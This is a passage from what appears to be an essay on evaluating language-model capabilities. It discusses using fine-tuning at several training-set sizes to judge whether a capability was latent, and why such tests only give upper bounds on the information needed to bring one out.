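Fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because with enough data it can teach a capability that was never there. Success after 100,000 examples is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do before. Evaluators should report scores for a range of training set sizes, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and try both RL and SFT, since the more efficient method may differ from task to task. They could also give the same training to a comparable model known to lack the capability. If that model needs 100 times as much data, the tested model probably had some of the capability before training.

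Such tests can only put an upper limit on the information needed. If 100 examples bring out a capability, then 100 are enough, but if they fail, 100 might still have been enough with a better prompt, learning rate or choice of examples. A developer can report which method its evaluators found that needed the least information, but cannot guarantee that nobody will find one that needs less.

For safety, the amount of information needed to bring out a capability may matter more than the mechanism, since a dangerous capability that anyone can bring out with ten examples is a problem however it works inside. But needing little information can't show that training amplified an existing mechanism. About 200 ordinary examples were enough to activate a dormant cue-following mechanism in a Llama base model, but building a new mechanism can also take little information, as with the single missing detector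 in the network that Boursier and Flammarion analysed.
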